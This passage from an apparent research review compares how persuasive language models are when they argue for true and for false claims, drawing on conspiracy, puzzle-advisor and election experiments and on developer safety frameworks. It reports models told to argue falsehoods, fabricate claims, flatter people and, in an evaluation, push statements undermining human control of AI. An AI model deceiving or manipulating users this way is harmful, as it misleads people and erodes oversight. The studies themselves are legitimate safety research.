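About 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Since the two groups' averages were nearly the same, the rest of the people who heard the case against must have moved less than the rest of those who heard the case for. If each large shift was 50 points, Study 1's averages would mean that the other 84% of people who heard the case against moved by only about 5 points on average, and the other 93% of people who heard the case for moved by about 11. The effect of refuting a theory would then have been concentrated in fewer people than the effect of promoting one.

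Some of this gap may come from the scale. People could fall by 40 points only if they started at 40 or above, and could rise by 40 only if they started at 60 or below. The average starting score was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise. Comparing only people who started between 40 and 60 would show how much of the gap remains.

False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the chatbot had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them, and a second chatbot with access to the transcript rebutted its claims. People typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. This is reassuring about harm to participants, but it is weak evidence of a truth advantage, because the researchers had endorsed the second chatbot after casting doubt on the first. A fair comparison would give a lying chatbot the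 same endorsement and have it rebut an honest one.

The clearest asymmetry was in the mock social media posts that participants wrote. Hearing the case against a conspiracy theory had a large beneficial effect on the posts, while hearing the case for it had little effect. This may be because people who have come to half-believe a theory don't want to be seen endorsing it. If real posts follow the same pattern, the false beliefs would spread less than the belief ratings suggest, although that would not help the people who hold them.

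In the first three studies, people with a stronger general tendency to believe in conspiracies were harder to talk out of a conspiracy theory, relative to how easily the chatbot could talk them into one. For an audience of such people, the truth advantage could well be negative.

### Whether refuting a falsehood counts as arguing for a truth

Costello and colleagues compared a chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory with one arguing against it. If the theory is false, its denial is true, so the second chatbot was arguing for a true claim. But arguing against a claim may be easier or harder than arguing for one, whether or not the claim is true.

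For example, suppose a persuader gains 6 points from defending a story instead of attacking one, and 4.5 points from arguing for the truth. The promoting chatbot would gain 6 points and the refuting chatbot 4.5, so an experiment like Study 1 would find a difference of 1.5 points and miss a real truth advantage. There is some reason to suspect a bonus for defending a story, since participants found the promoting chatbot more collaborative and, in Burkovskaya and Starkov's model, causal links are easier to establish than to rule out. If attacking a story is actually easier, Study 1 would instead have missed an advantage for falsehood.

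A study could separate the two by including conspiracies that really happened, such as Watergate, and having the chatbot argue for and against those too. This would be hard to do while letting participants choose their own theories.

Letting them choose also means that some of the theories may be true, and counting a true theory as false shrinks the measured truth advantage. The origin of COVID-19, for example, is still in dispute. The screening model also had instructions to accept loosely related topics such as cryptid sightings.

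Conspiracy theories also have more arguments behind them than most false claims. Enthusiasts have spent decades collecting suggestive evidence for them, and language models have been trained on it. A chatbot arguing for a false claim that nobody has ever believed would have much less material to draw on. So Study 1 is good evidence that GPT-4o could argue about equally well for and against popular conspiracy theories, but it is weaker evidence about other falsehoods.

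### Questions with a right answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these problems by using 30 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. About half were physics puzzles, such as which way a helium balloon moves in an accelerating car (forwards). The others covered logic, probability and general knowledge. In a trial run, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, so unlike in the earlier quiz, prior knowledge did not favour the right answers.

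Participants first answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" that argued for an assigned answer, and answered again. The instructions warned that the advisor might not always be correct, but did not disclose that it had been assigned a side. The compliance rate used here is how often participants switched to the advisor's answer when their first answer had differed from it.

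In Experiment 1, the last question was one the student was particularly unsure about. The advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, succeeded 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one. The difference wasn't significant, but 123 students were too few to show that the two rates were equal. The published test for changes in confidence implies an interval for the difference from about 20 points in favour of falsehood to 5 in favour of truth. Experiment 2, with 128 students, also found no significant difference on the last question.

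The results were different for the first question each student discussed, which was one they felt very sure about. Across Experiments 1 and 2, the model changed students' minds on this question 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 57% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

Jones and colleagues then pooled the first and last questions from all four experiments, leaving out those where the advisor's earlier honesty was tied to whether it was telling the truth now. That gave 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant. The pooled rates were 81% for right answers and 71% for wrong ones. The fitted truth advantage rose with confidence, from about 1 point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%.

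The confidence scale ran from 0 for no idea to 100 for certain, so 50% confidence in one of two answers means roughly a 75% chance of being right, not a coin toss. Costello and colleagues excluded everyone outside the range from 25% to 75%. Nearly all of their participants were therefore unsure enough that, based on the puzzle experiments, we would expect almost no truth advantage. The two teams' results agree where their data overlap, and the conspiracy studies didn't include the kind of people among whom Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage.

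The table shows the main comparisons. The last column gives the probability that a persuaded person's new answer is right, for questions on which half of people's original answers were right.

| Who was persuading whom | Right answers | Wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Probability if convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, people unsure (Experiment 1, last question) | 76% | 82% | 0.9 | 48% |
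| Model, people sure (Experiments 1 and 2, first question) | 84% | 57% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Model in conversation, people sure (Experiment 3, early questions, no feedback) | 81% | 48% | 1.7 | 63% |
| Bare hint, people sure (Experiment 3, early questions, no feedback) | 25% | 32% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Human, people sure (Experiment 4, last question) | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 66% |
| Model, people sure (Experiment 4, last question) | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 55% |

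All of these figures share a limitation. The advisor disagreed with the participant, so it argued for the truth only with people who were wrong and for falsehoods only with people who were right. The truth advantage could therefore just mean that people hold on to right answers more firmly than wrong ones, regardless of the arguments they hear.

### What a conversation adds to a bare hint

Experiment 3 helps to rule out the explanation that people hold on to right answers more firmly than wrong ones. Half of its 420 students talked to the model, and the other half saw only a hint, which stated that a certain answer was correct but gave no argument. If the explanation were right, hints should have moved fewer people away from right answers than away from wrong ones. But among students who received no feedback, false hints worked 32% of the time and true hints 25%.

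In conversation, the same kinds of claims succeeded 81% of the time when they were true and 48% when they were false. Arguing therefore raised the model's success by 56 percentage points when it was right and by 16 when it was wrong. Alexander would expect this of an asymmetric weapon, since argument helped both kinds of claims but helped true ones much more.

The comparison was exploratory, however. Each advisor was either always right or always wrong in these early questions, so some of the gap could have come from trust that built up as they went on. Unlike Experiments 1 and 2, this experiment showed little sign of a gap on the first question (65% against 59%).

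The last question in Experiment 3 also shows that the protection is limited. It was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The model talked 42% of students out of the correct answer, compared with 17% for a bare hint.

### Track records and feedback

People could also protect themselves by learning which advisors to ignore. Jones and colleagues tested this by making the model right about all, half or none of the first four questions. In Experiment 1, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model succeeded 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong.

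In Experiment 2 nobody learned the correct answers, and the three rates were 90%, 88% and 89%. Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern on questions that students were sure about. With feedback, a model that had always been right persuaded 67% of students to give up a correct answer, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback the rates were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

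So the kind of reputation Little describes restrains a persuader only if listeners find out who was right. In the experiments, an authoritative correction arrived within minutes. People who ask a chatbot about a diet or a pension may wait years to learn whether the advice was good, and may never know whether the chatbot was to blame.

Feedback also makes a model more persuasive when it answers honestly for a while before lying, like Barnes's imagined assistant bot. In Experiment 1, after four answers confirmed as right, the model persuaded 96% of unsure students to accept a false one. But much of that trust was there from the start. In Experiment 4, a model with no track record changed people's minds 83% of the time, compared with 90% after four honest answers, which wasn't a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting a model and lose that trust when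 they see it make mistakes.

Students without feedback were more likely to reject false claims than true ones on the early questions, yet they trusted the advisor just as much afterwards. A Bayesian would have trusted the advisor less after rejecting several of its claims. These students may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

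Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell why the advisor kept getting things wrong. Those who had talked to the always-wrong model rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Which explanation is right matters outside the experiment, because a chatbot that is bad at physics may be fine at cooking, while one instructed to mislead people may also mislead them about other subjects.

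### People and models compared

In Experiment 4, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. This time the last question was one that people felt sure about. Human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with right answers and 63% with wrong ones.

The likelihood ratios are about 2.0 for people and 1.2 for the model. The researchers chose the questions so that half of participants' original answers were right, which makes 50% a sensible starting level of confidence. Someone who changes their answer after talking to another person should therefore be 66% confident in the new one, but only 55% confident after talking to the model, which is little better than chance. Answers that failed to persuade were about equally likely to be right whether a person (34%) or the model (37%) had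 argued for them.

GPT-5 outperformed the human persuaders by 13 points when arguing for right answers and by 30 when arguing for wrong ones. Claude's lead in the earlier quiz was also larger for wrong answers. These results suggest that models owe more of their lead to being good at defending falsehoods, but in Experiment 4 the difference between the human and model truth advantages was not significant (p = 0.27). The model's own truth advantage was also just short of significant (p = 0.06), so the data are compatible with its having no truth advantage or one as large as the humans'.

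The human persuaders were ordinary participants who might not have known the answer, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. One supported a true claim by saying that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A physics teacher might have been more persuasive for both right and wrong answers, but nobody knows for which the gain would have been larger.

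### Why the truth sometimes has an advantage

The listener's knowledge is probably the most important part of the explanation. In the pooled data, as people's initial confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's predicted success fell from 82% to 60% with those who were initially right, but only from 83% to 77% with those who were initially wrong. Confidence alone doesn't explain this difference, because about 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. More likely, people who are confidently right often have a good reason for their answer and can test the model's argument against it in a conversation, which a bare hint doesn't let them do.

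Students who said they knew more about physics or logic were no harder to persuade about it, which doesn't fit this explanation so well. Those who said they knew more about probability may have been slightly easier to persuade. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard resisted best. But only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so this is a weak test of Socrates' claim that the orator would fail before an audience of doctors. Knowing why a particular answer is right may also help more than general familiarity with a subject.

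A second explanation is that some falsehoods are hard to defend. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. Models that had to argue for day 5 admitted the right answer in 54% of those conversations. Across all the experiments, models conceded in 8% of the conversations where they defended a wrong answer, and in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a right one.

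Concessions explain only part of the truth advantage. When Jones and colleagues left them out, the pooled advantage in log-odds fell from 0.55 to 0.43 and was no longer quite significant, though it depended more strongly on confidence. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 never conceded and still did somewhat better when arguing for right answers. On a few questions, wrong answers had the advantage. For example, the models were less successful at defending the fact that the repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1 than the intuitive claim that it is slightly less.

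The kind of question probably matters for the same reason. When models defended wrong answers to the puzzles, they made false statements in 94% of conversations, and hardly any persuader misled people with true statements alone. Most of what GPT-4o said about conspiracy theories was accurate, even when it was promoting them. A persuader can find plenty of suggestive evidence about the Kennedy assassination, but no true statement suggests a wrong puzzle answer, such as that a jar is half full on day 5. To defend that answer, a persuader has to get a step of the reasoning wrong, and a careful listener can sometimes find the mistake.

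A model can flatter a participant whether the claim it argues for is true or false. Flattery was the only tactic in a model's opening message that predicted success, and the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the model used it. Flattery was not randomly assigned, however, so it may not have caused the success.

The third possibility is that persuaders argue better for what they already believe, and language models mostly lean towards the right answer. The truth advantage would then be an advantage for whichever answer the model leans towards. True claims could lose it on topics where the training data are wrong, or if a developer trained the model to favour a falsehood.

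The human persuaders offer a partial test, because they had all answered the questions themselves. On the last question, they succeeded about as often when they argued for their own original answer (50%) as when they argued against it (48%). Their truth advantage was larger when they argued against it. They succeeded 74% of the time when the answer they had originally rejected was right, and only 26% when it was wrong. Some may have found it hard to argue for something they thought was false, but that can't explain why they did so well with right answers they had not believed. These percentages come from about 120 conversations split four ways, so they are quite uncertain.

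For models, the evidence is indirect. GPT-4o would presumably reject most conspiracy theories if asked about them, so a strong bias towards its own view should have made it better at arguing against them than for them. On average it wasn't, although the effect could have been hidden if defending a story is easier than rebutting one. A direct test would take questions that a model gets wrong and assign it to argue for each answer. If it argued better for its own mistaken answer, its apparent truth advantage on other questions would be partly due to bias.

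## What makes language models persuasive, and what it costs in accuracy

The experiments with puzzles and conspiracy theories measured how well models argue for true and false claims, but most of the evidence on why their arguments work comes from studies of political persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, December 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and most of the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

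Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model, usually for about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, they moved 9.4 points towards the model's side on average across conditions. GPT-4o moved people more when it talked with them (about 9 points) than when they just read a 200-word message from it (6 points). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear benefit from interaction, but it was a smaller study.

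### Four ways to make a model more persuasive

The first way to make a model more persuasive is to make it bigger. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, and found that ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points. Among open models, which anyone can download and modify, the gain was 1.8 points when all were given the same conversational training. Among commercial models, which each company refines in its own way, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, although the two were thought to be the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points that a hundredfold increase in computation would add, going by the overall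 trend.

Post-training for persuasion can therefore matter more than model size. The researchers tried two methods. One trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which had no significant effect (+0.3 points). The other used a reward model, a second model that scores the persuader's replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn the persuader wrote at least twelve replies, and the listener saw only the one with the highest score.

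The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3. It made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer's safeguards on its best models therefore offer limited protection, because someone with modest resources can train a small model instead. The reward model added only 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because the twelve replies it chose from were too similar for the choice to matter much.

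Changing the prompt could also make the model more persuasive. The basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Seven others recommended particular strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening, did worse than the basic prompt. They might work better for human persuaders if people find AI less empathetic.

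Personalisation, the method that has probably caused the most public worry, added only 0.4 points. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age and political party. No version added more than a point. Models without this information could still respond to what the person said, so the result shows only that giving a model information about someone adds little to what it can learn by talking to them.

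### Information density

The prompt to use facts and evidence also produced the highest information density (the number of checkable factual claims per conversation). With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims, compared with fewer than ten with the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

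The number of claims explains less of the reward model's success. In open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, that would increase persuasion by about 0.35 points, but the actual increase was 2.3 points. The first few claims may count for more than later ones, which would close some of the gap. The reward model was probably also picking replies for other qualities, such as how well a fact addressed the listener's objection.

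Hackenburg also led the 2026 experiments with expert debaters, which included 18,978 conversations. In these experiments, AI beat randomly recruited members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

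The debaters then trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. Afterward they made about 50% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which was not significant. They matched the AI's persuasiveness only when it was limited to human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

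These limits reduced the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the unrestricted AI had no significant advantage over people.

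Still, some claims seem to be more persuasive than others. The published figures imply that coaching raised the debaters' claims per conversation from about 3 to about 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so the debaters were more persuasive per claim. They may have chosen better facts, or been good at things that a count of claims doesn't measure. The restrictions also shortened the AI's messages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer claims from that of fewer words, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

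Information may also matter less for getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action. In their own test, they had an AI explain what individual donations to Save the Children achieve, then gave participants £1 to keep or donate. People who had talked to the AI gave about 15p more than those who had talked to professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

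### Accuracy usually falls as persuasion rises

Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments, with the same kind of ratings as in the conspiracy studies. On a sample of claims, the ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). If a score above 50 out of 100 counts as accurate, 81% of the claims were accurate. The table shows how some of the changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

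| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation, same conversational training | +1.8 points | Rose |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
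| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −10 to −16 points in the most persuasive models |

Persuasiveness and accuracy do not always trade off. Among models with the same post-training, bigger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on persuasive conversations improved accuracy without making models less persuasive. The losses in accuracy came from choosing replies for their persuasive effect, asking models for more facts, and unidentified changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o.

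The reward model was trained only to predict how much people's views would change, so its training did not favor true claims. It is less obvious why asking a model for facts leads it to make more false claims. One plausible explanation is that the model first uses the facts it has learned best and then, when more are needed, produces statistics and details that it has learned poorly or makes up.

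Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation would have an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with this combination contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That is roughly 16 accurate claims instead of 5, and 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1, so inaccurate claims increased by a larger factor.

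### Whether the inaccuracy itself persuades

Models might become less accurate because false claims are more persuasive, or because making more claims leads to more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their 2025 experiments, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims were linked to greater persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, and its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the standard prompt for facts, not a significant difference.

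The published p-value implies an interval from about 1.7 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the instruction to fabricate probably didn't help much. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra false claim in every two conversations of 20 claims each, so this is a weak test of what a determined liar could achieve.

False claims may persuade people as well as true ones do. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims alone. If the inaccurate claims had not contributed to persuasion, leaving them out should have improved the prediction.

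Persuasion depends less on the truth when a persuader can invent claims to make up for a lack of supporting facts. Suppose 25 facts support one position and 10 support the other, and each claim adds 0.3 points of persuasion whether or not it is true. If both sides must be accurate, the first has an advantage of 4.5 points. If the second side can invent 15 claims, that advantage disappears. So even if inaccuracy is only a by-product in most conversations, it can still be very useful to someone defending a falsehood. Consistent with this, when Costello and colleagues told a model to use only accurate claims, its case for conspiracy theories became weaker.

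Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why the number of claims matters. Each claim may make people slightly more convinced, a longer list may be more likely to include a claim the listener cares about, or people may take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. If people are responding to length, the content of the claims would hardly matter as long as they sounded plausible.

### Accuracy on the two sides of an election

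Models can also be much less accurate when arguing for one side than for the other. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Preferences among the 2,306 participants in the United States moved by about 3 points out of 100. In Canada and Poland, the models changed the stated vote of roughly one in ten people who had not initially supported the model's candidate.

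An AI fact-checker rated the models' messages for accuracy from 0 to 100. Based on the researchers' regression for the US election, opening messages averaged about 88 when the model argued for Kamala Harris and 53 when it argued for Donald Trump. By the fourth message, the averages were about 92 and 83. Twelve other models showed a similar difference in their opening messages. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that models were less accurate for right-leaning candidates in all three countries. Nature Asia (2025) quotes their conclusion that political persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when the models are instructed to be truthful.

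The fact-checker could have been biased, so the researchers asked 801 Democrats and Republicans, in nearly equal numbers, to judge its ratings of 80 messages. On average, they agreed with each rating. But the scores measure more than false statements. The fact-checker gave one message 25 out of 100 partly because the message credited Trump with economic growth without mentioning that the growth had begun under Barack Obama, which is closer to paltering than to lying. A low score can therefore mean that a message was one-sided, so false statements don't account for the whole gap between the candidates' scores.

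In the published peer reviews and replies for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the researchers report no association between accuracy and persuasion. The model arguing for Trump was less accurate than the one arguing for Harris and, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than conversations about character. However, the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, and voters may have had more to learn about Harris than about Trump.

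Lin and colleagues also told some models not to use facts, which made the models less persuasive in both Canada and Poland. In Canada, the share of people intending to vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 points after a standard conversation with a model supporting him, but by only 2.5 when the model avoided facts. Telling a model in Poland not to personalise its arguments made no significant difference.

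One reviewer objected that the prompt did much more than remove facts, because it also banned rationality, critical thinking and counterevidence. The experiment therefore shows that facts and reasoning together make models more persuasive, but not how much each contributes. The small effects in the United States are consistent with this. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans already knew so much about Trump that a model could tell them little new.

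### Are people right to be moved by facts?

Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that these findings are good news because models persuade as people do, by giving evidence and making arguments. People would have little defence if models exploited psychological weaknesses instead. Stafford notes that books can also be full of lies, yet we don't think of them as manipulation machines. Stafford also expects that voters who hear from one model will hear from the other side too, and that people will trust models less if they start giving false facts. Over time, on this view, the advantage should go to whoever makes the case that best fits the truth.

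Stafford also thought that the models in the 2025 experiments weren't especially persuasive, and that the influences behind people's original views would restore those views. The first point looks weaker now that AI has beaten champion debaters. The second has held up better, since about 40% of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 experiments remained after a month, and most of the AI's effect in the 2026 experiments had faded by the follow-up.

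The main objection is that people can respond to evidence only as well as they can judge it, and they can't check facts while they are talking. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. Participants' sense that the AI had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Their feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Someone who sincerely wants to follow the evidence may therefore be persuaded by whoever makes the most claims, whether or not they are accurate.

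Checking a few claims afterwards would help. With the prompt for facts, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate. At that rate, a listener who looks up three claims at random has a 76% chance of finding at least one that is wrong. This supports Stafford's view that unreliable models will get a bad reputation, at least among people who check. Checking wouldn't catch the supplement company's chatbot, which misleads people without saying anything false. The puzzle experiments also showed that people who never learn the right answers keep trusting an advisor that is always wrong.

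Distrust can also reduce persuasion without making it any more sensitive to the truth. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers asked ChatGPT to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and told it not to fabricate evidence or deceive them. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, so distrust made them less likely to give up their misconceptions even though the persuader was honest. Distrust produces a truth advantage only if people mainly distrust the models that deserve it, and for that they need some way to tell which ones do.

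Stafford's point about hearing both sides applies best to elections, where opponents have a strong incentive to reply. Nobody is likely to reply to a private conversation about a supplement or a pension. Even in elections, a reply might only add more claims that voters can't check. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if listeners can't filter out false claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the models.

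### What political issues can show about truth-independence

These experiments can't measure whether models are more persuasive when they argue for true claims than for false ones, because most political questions have no agreed true answer. A model that is equally persuasive for and against a tax might not be equally persuasive for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism.

The accuracy figures concern the claims a model uses as support, which can be false even when its conclusion is true. The tutor who invents studies to support true conclusions would score badly on accuracy and well on truth advantage, while a palterer, who misleads people with true statements, would do the reverse. So the finding that 30% of a highly persuasive model's claims were inaccurate doesn't mean that 30% of the people it convinced ended up on the wrong side of the issue.

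Researchers could still use political conversations to measure a truth advantage directly for the claims that support a policy, even though the policy itself has no right answer. At the end, they could ask people whether they believed particular claims the model had made, some true and some false, as well as whether they supported the policy, and compare their answers with a control group's. The weak link between inaccuracy and suspicion suggests that the advantage would be small.

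If people are persuaded by the number of claims a model makes (its information density), then arguing for the truth should give a model the least advantage on subjects with a lot of evidence that is hard to check, including much of medicine, economics and history. Most political issues are also more like the Kennedy assassination than the sourdough puzzle, because a model can find plenty of facts that seem to support either side.

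## What developers and regulators test for

If the accuracy of persuasive models depends mainly on the people who build and deploy them, it matters what those people test for. Companies and regulators test for capability, propensity or harm, sometimes more than one, but they rarely compare how persuasive a model is when it argues for true claims and for false ones.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google adds it

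OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the first version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and graded each risk from low to critical.

OpenAI's persuasion tests measured how well a model can persuade. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist who tries to get money out of another model. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get another model to say a secret codeword without noticing. OpenAI also had people judge the persuasiveness of arguments in a test based on r/ChangeMyView. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) groups that test with Anthropic's 2024 study of persuasiveness, because in both, the people who judged the arguments hadn't supplied the prompts. This design is cheaper and less risky than a live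 conversation, but the model can't adapt to the person it is trying to persuade. None of these tests measures whether a model is more persuasive when its claims are true.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The revised framework covers only "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of its problems needed solutions from society as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead rely on its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and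 investigations of misuse.

OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought only the last criterion could explain the decision, and objected that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo. Severity seems at least as likely, since OpenAI mentions its definition of severe harm in the same sentence as the decision. That definition covers only deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a model that swung an election might not meet it, though one that talked a million people out of effective medical treatment could.

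OpenAI commits to testing the risks it tracks on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that the results reflect what the model can do. Since OpenAI removed persuasion from those risks, the commitment no longer covers it.

Google did the opposite five months later, when Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Google also sets an alert threshold to warn it that a model may be nearing the level. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can still release a model that reaches the level if safeguards reduce the risk enough. It may consider whether other public models already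 have the same capability when it judges the risk. The 2026 version added lower warning levels for some other risks but not for manipulation. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the manipulation level "exploratory".

### Google's studies with people

The evidence behind Google's threshold comes from the experiments that compared two system prompts with hidden goals. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 and then either exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro or, in the control group, turned over information cards. Afterwards they could commit to an action, first in principle and then with real money.

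The cards also favoured one option. The studies therefore measure what a conversation with a model adds to one-sided reading, and could understate the total effect of one-sided information.

These studies measure more than OpenAI's tests did. They cover propensity and changes in belief, and they use the commitments as a stand-in for harm, which researchers can't ethically cause. Gemini changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries, and how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success. A developer therefore can't infer how many people changed their minds by counting flattery and false urgency in transcripts.

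The model argued for whichever option the researchers assigned, and they counted any movement towards that option as success, whether it corrected someone's mistake or created one.

Google's 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which used this kind of test, found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models but found no evidence that it was better at it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, point out that the average odds of belief change had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, with error bars that covered most of the chart. They think the most likely explanation is that the new model persuades better. Doubled odds are the best single estimate, but the data are so uncertain that they fit no improvement almost as well. For a safety threshold, the largest effect consistent with the data is more useful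 than the best estimate, and here it would have been very large.

### The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation

Kowal and Timm of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, developed the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), which measures only a model's propensity to attempt persuasion. An attempt is any message that apparently aims to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works. A message that fails with one person may succeed with a more vulnerable one, and researchers could not ethically test whether terrorist recruitment works on volunteers.

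The model under test is instructed to persuade a user that a given statement is true. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 out of 100. The two models talk for three rounds. Another model labels whether each of the persuader's messages attempts to persuade, and a separate checker looks for refusals. The test uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, statements that undermine human control of AI, and calls for plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping.

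Kowal and colleagues chose a yes-or-no label because models were poor at grading the strength of a persuasion attempt. The grader did barely better than chance on a 100-level scale, but on the yes-or-no question it agreed with the majority of three human labellers 84% of the time.

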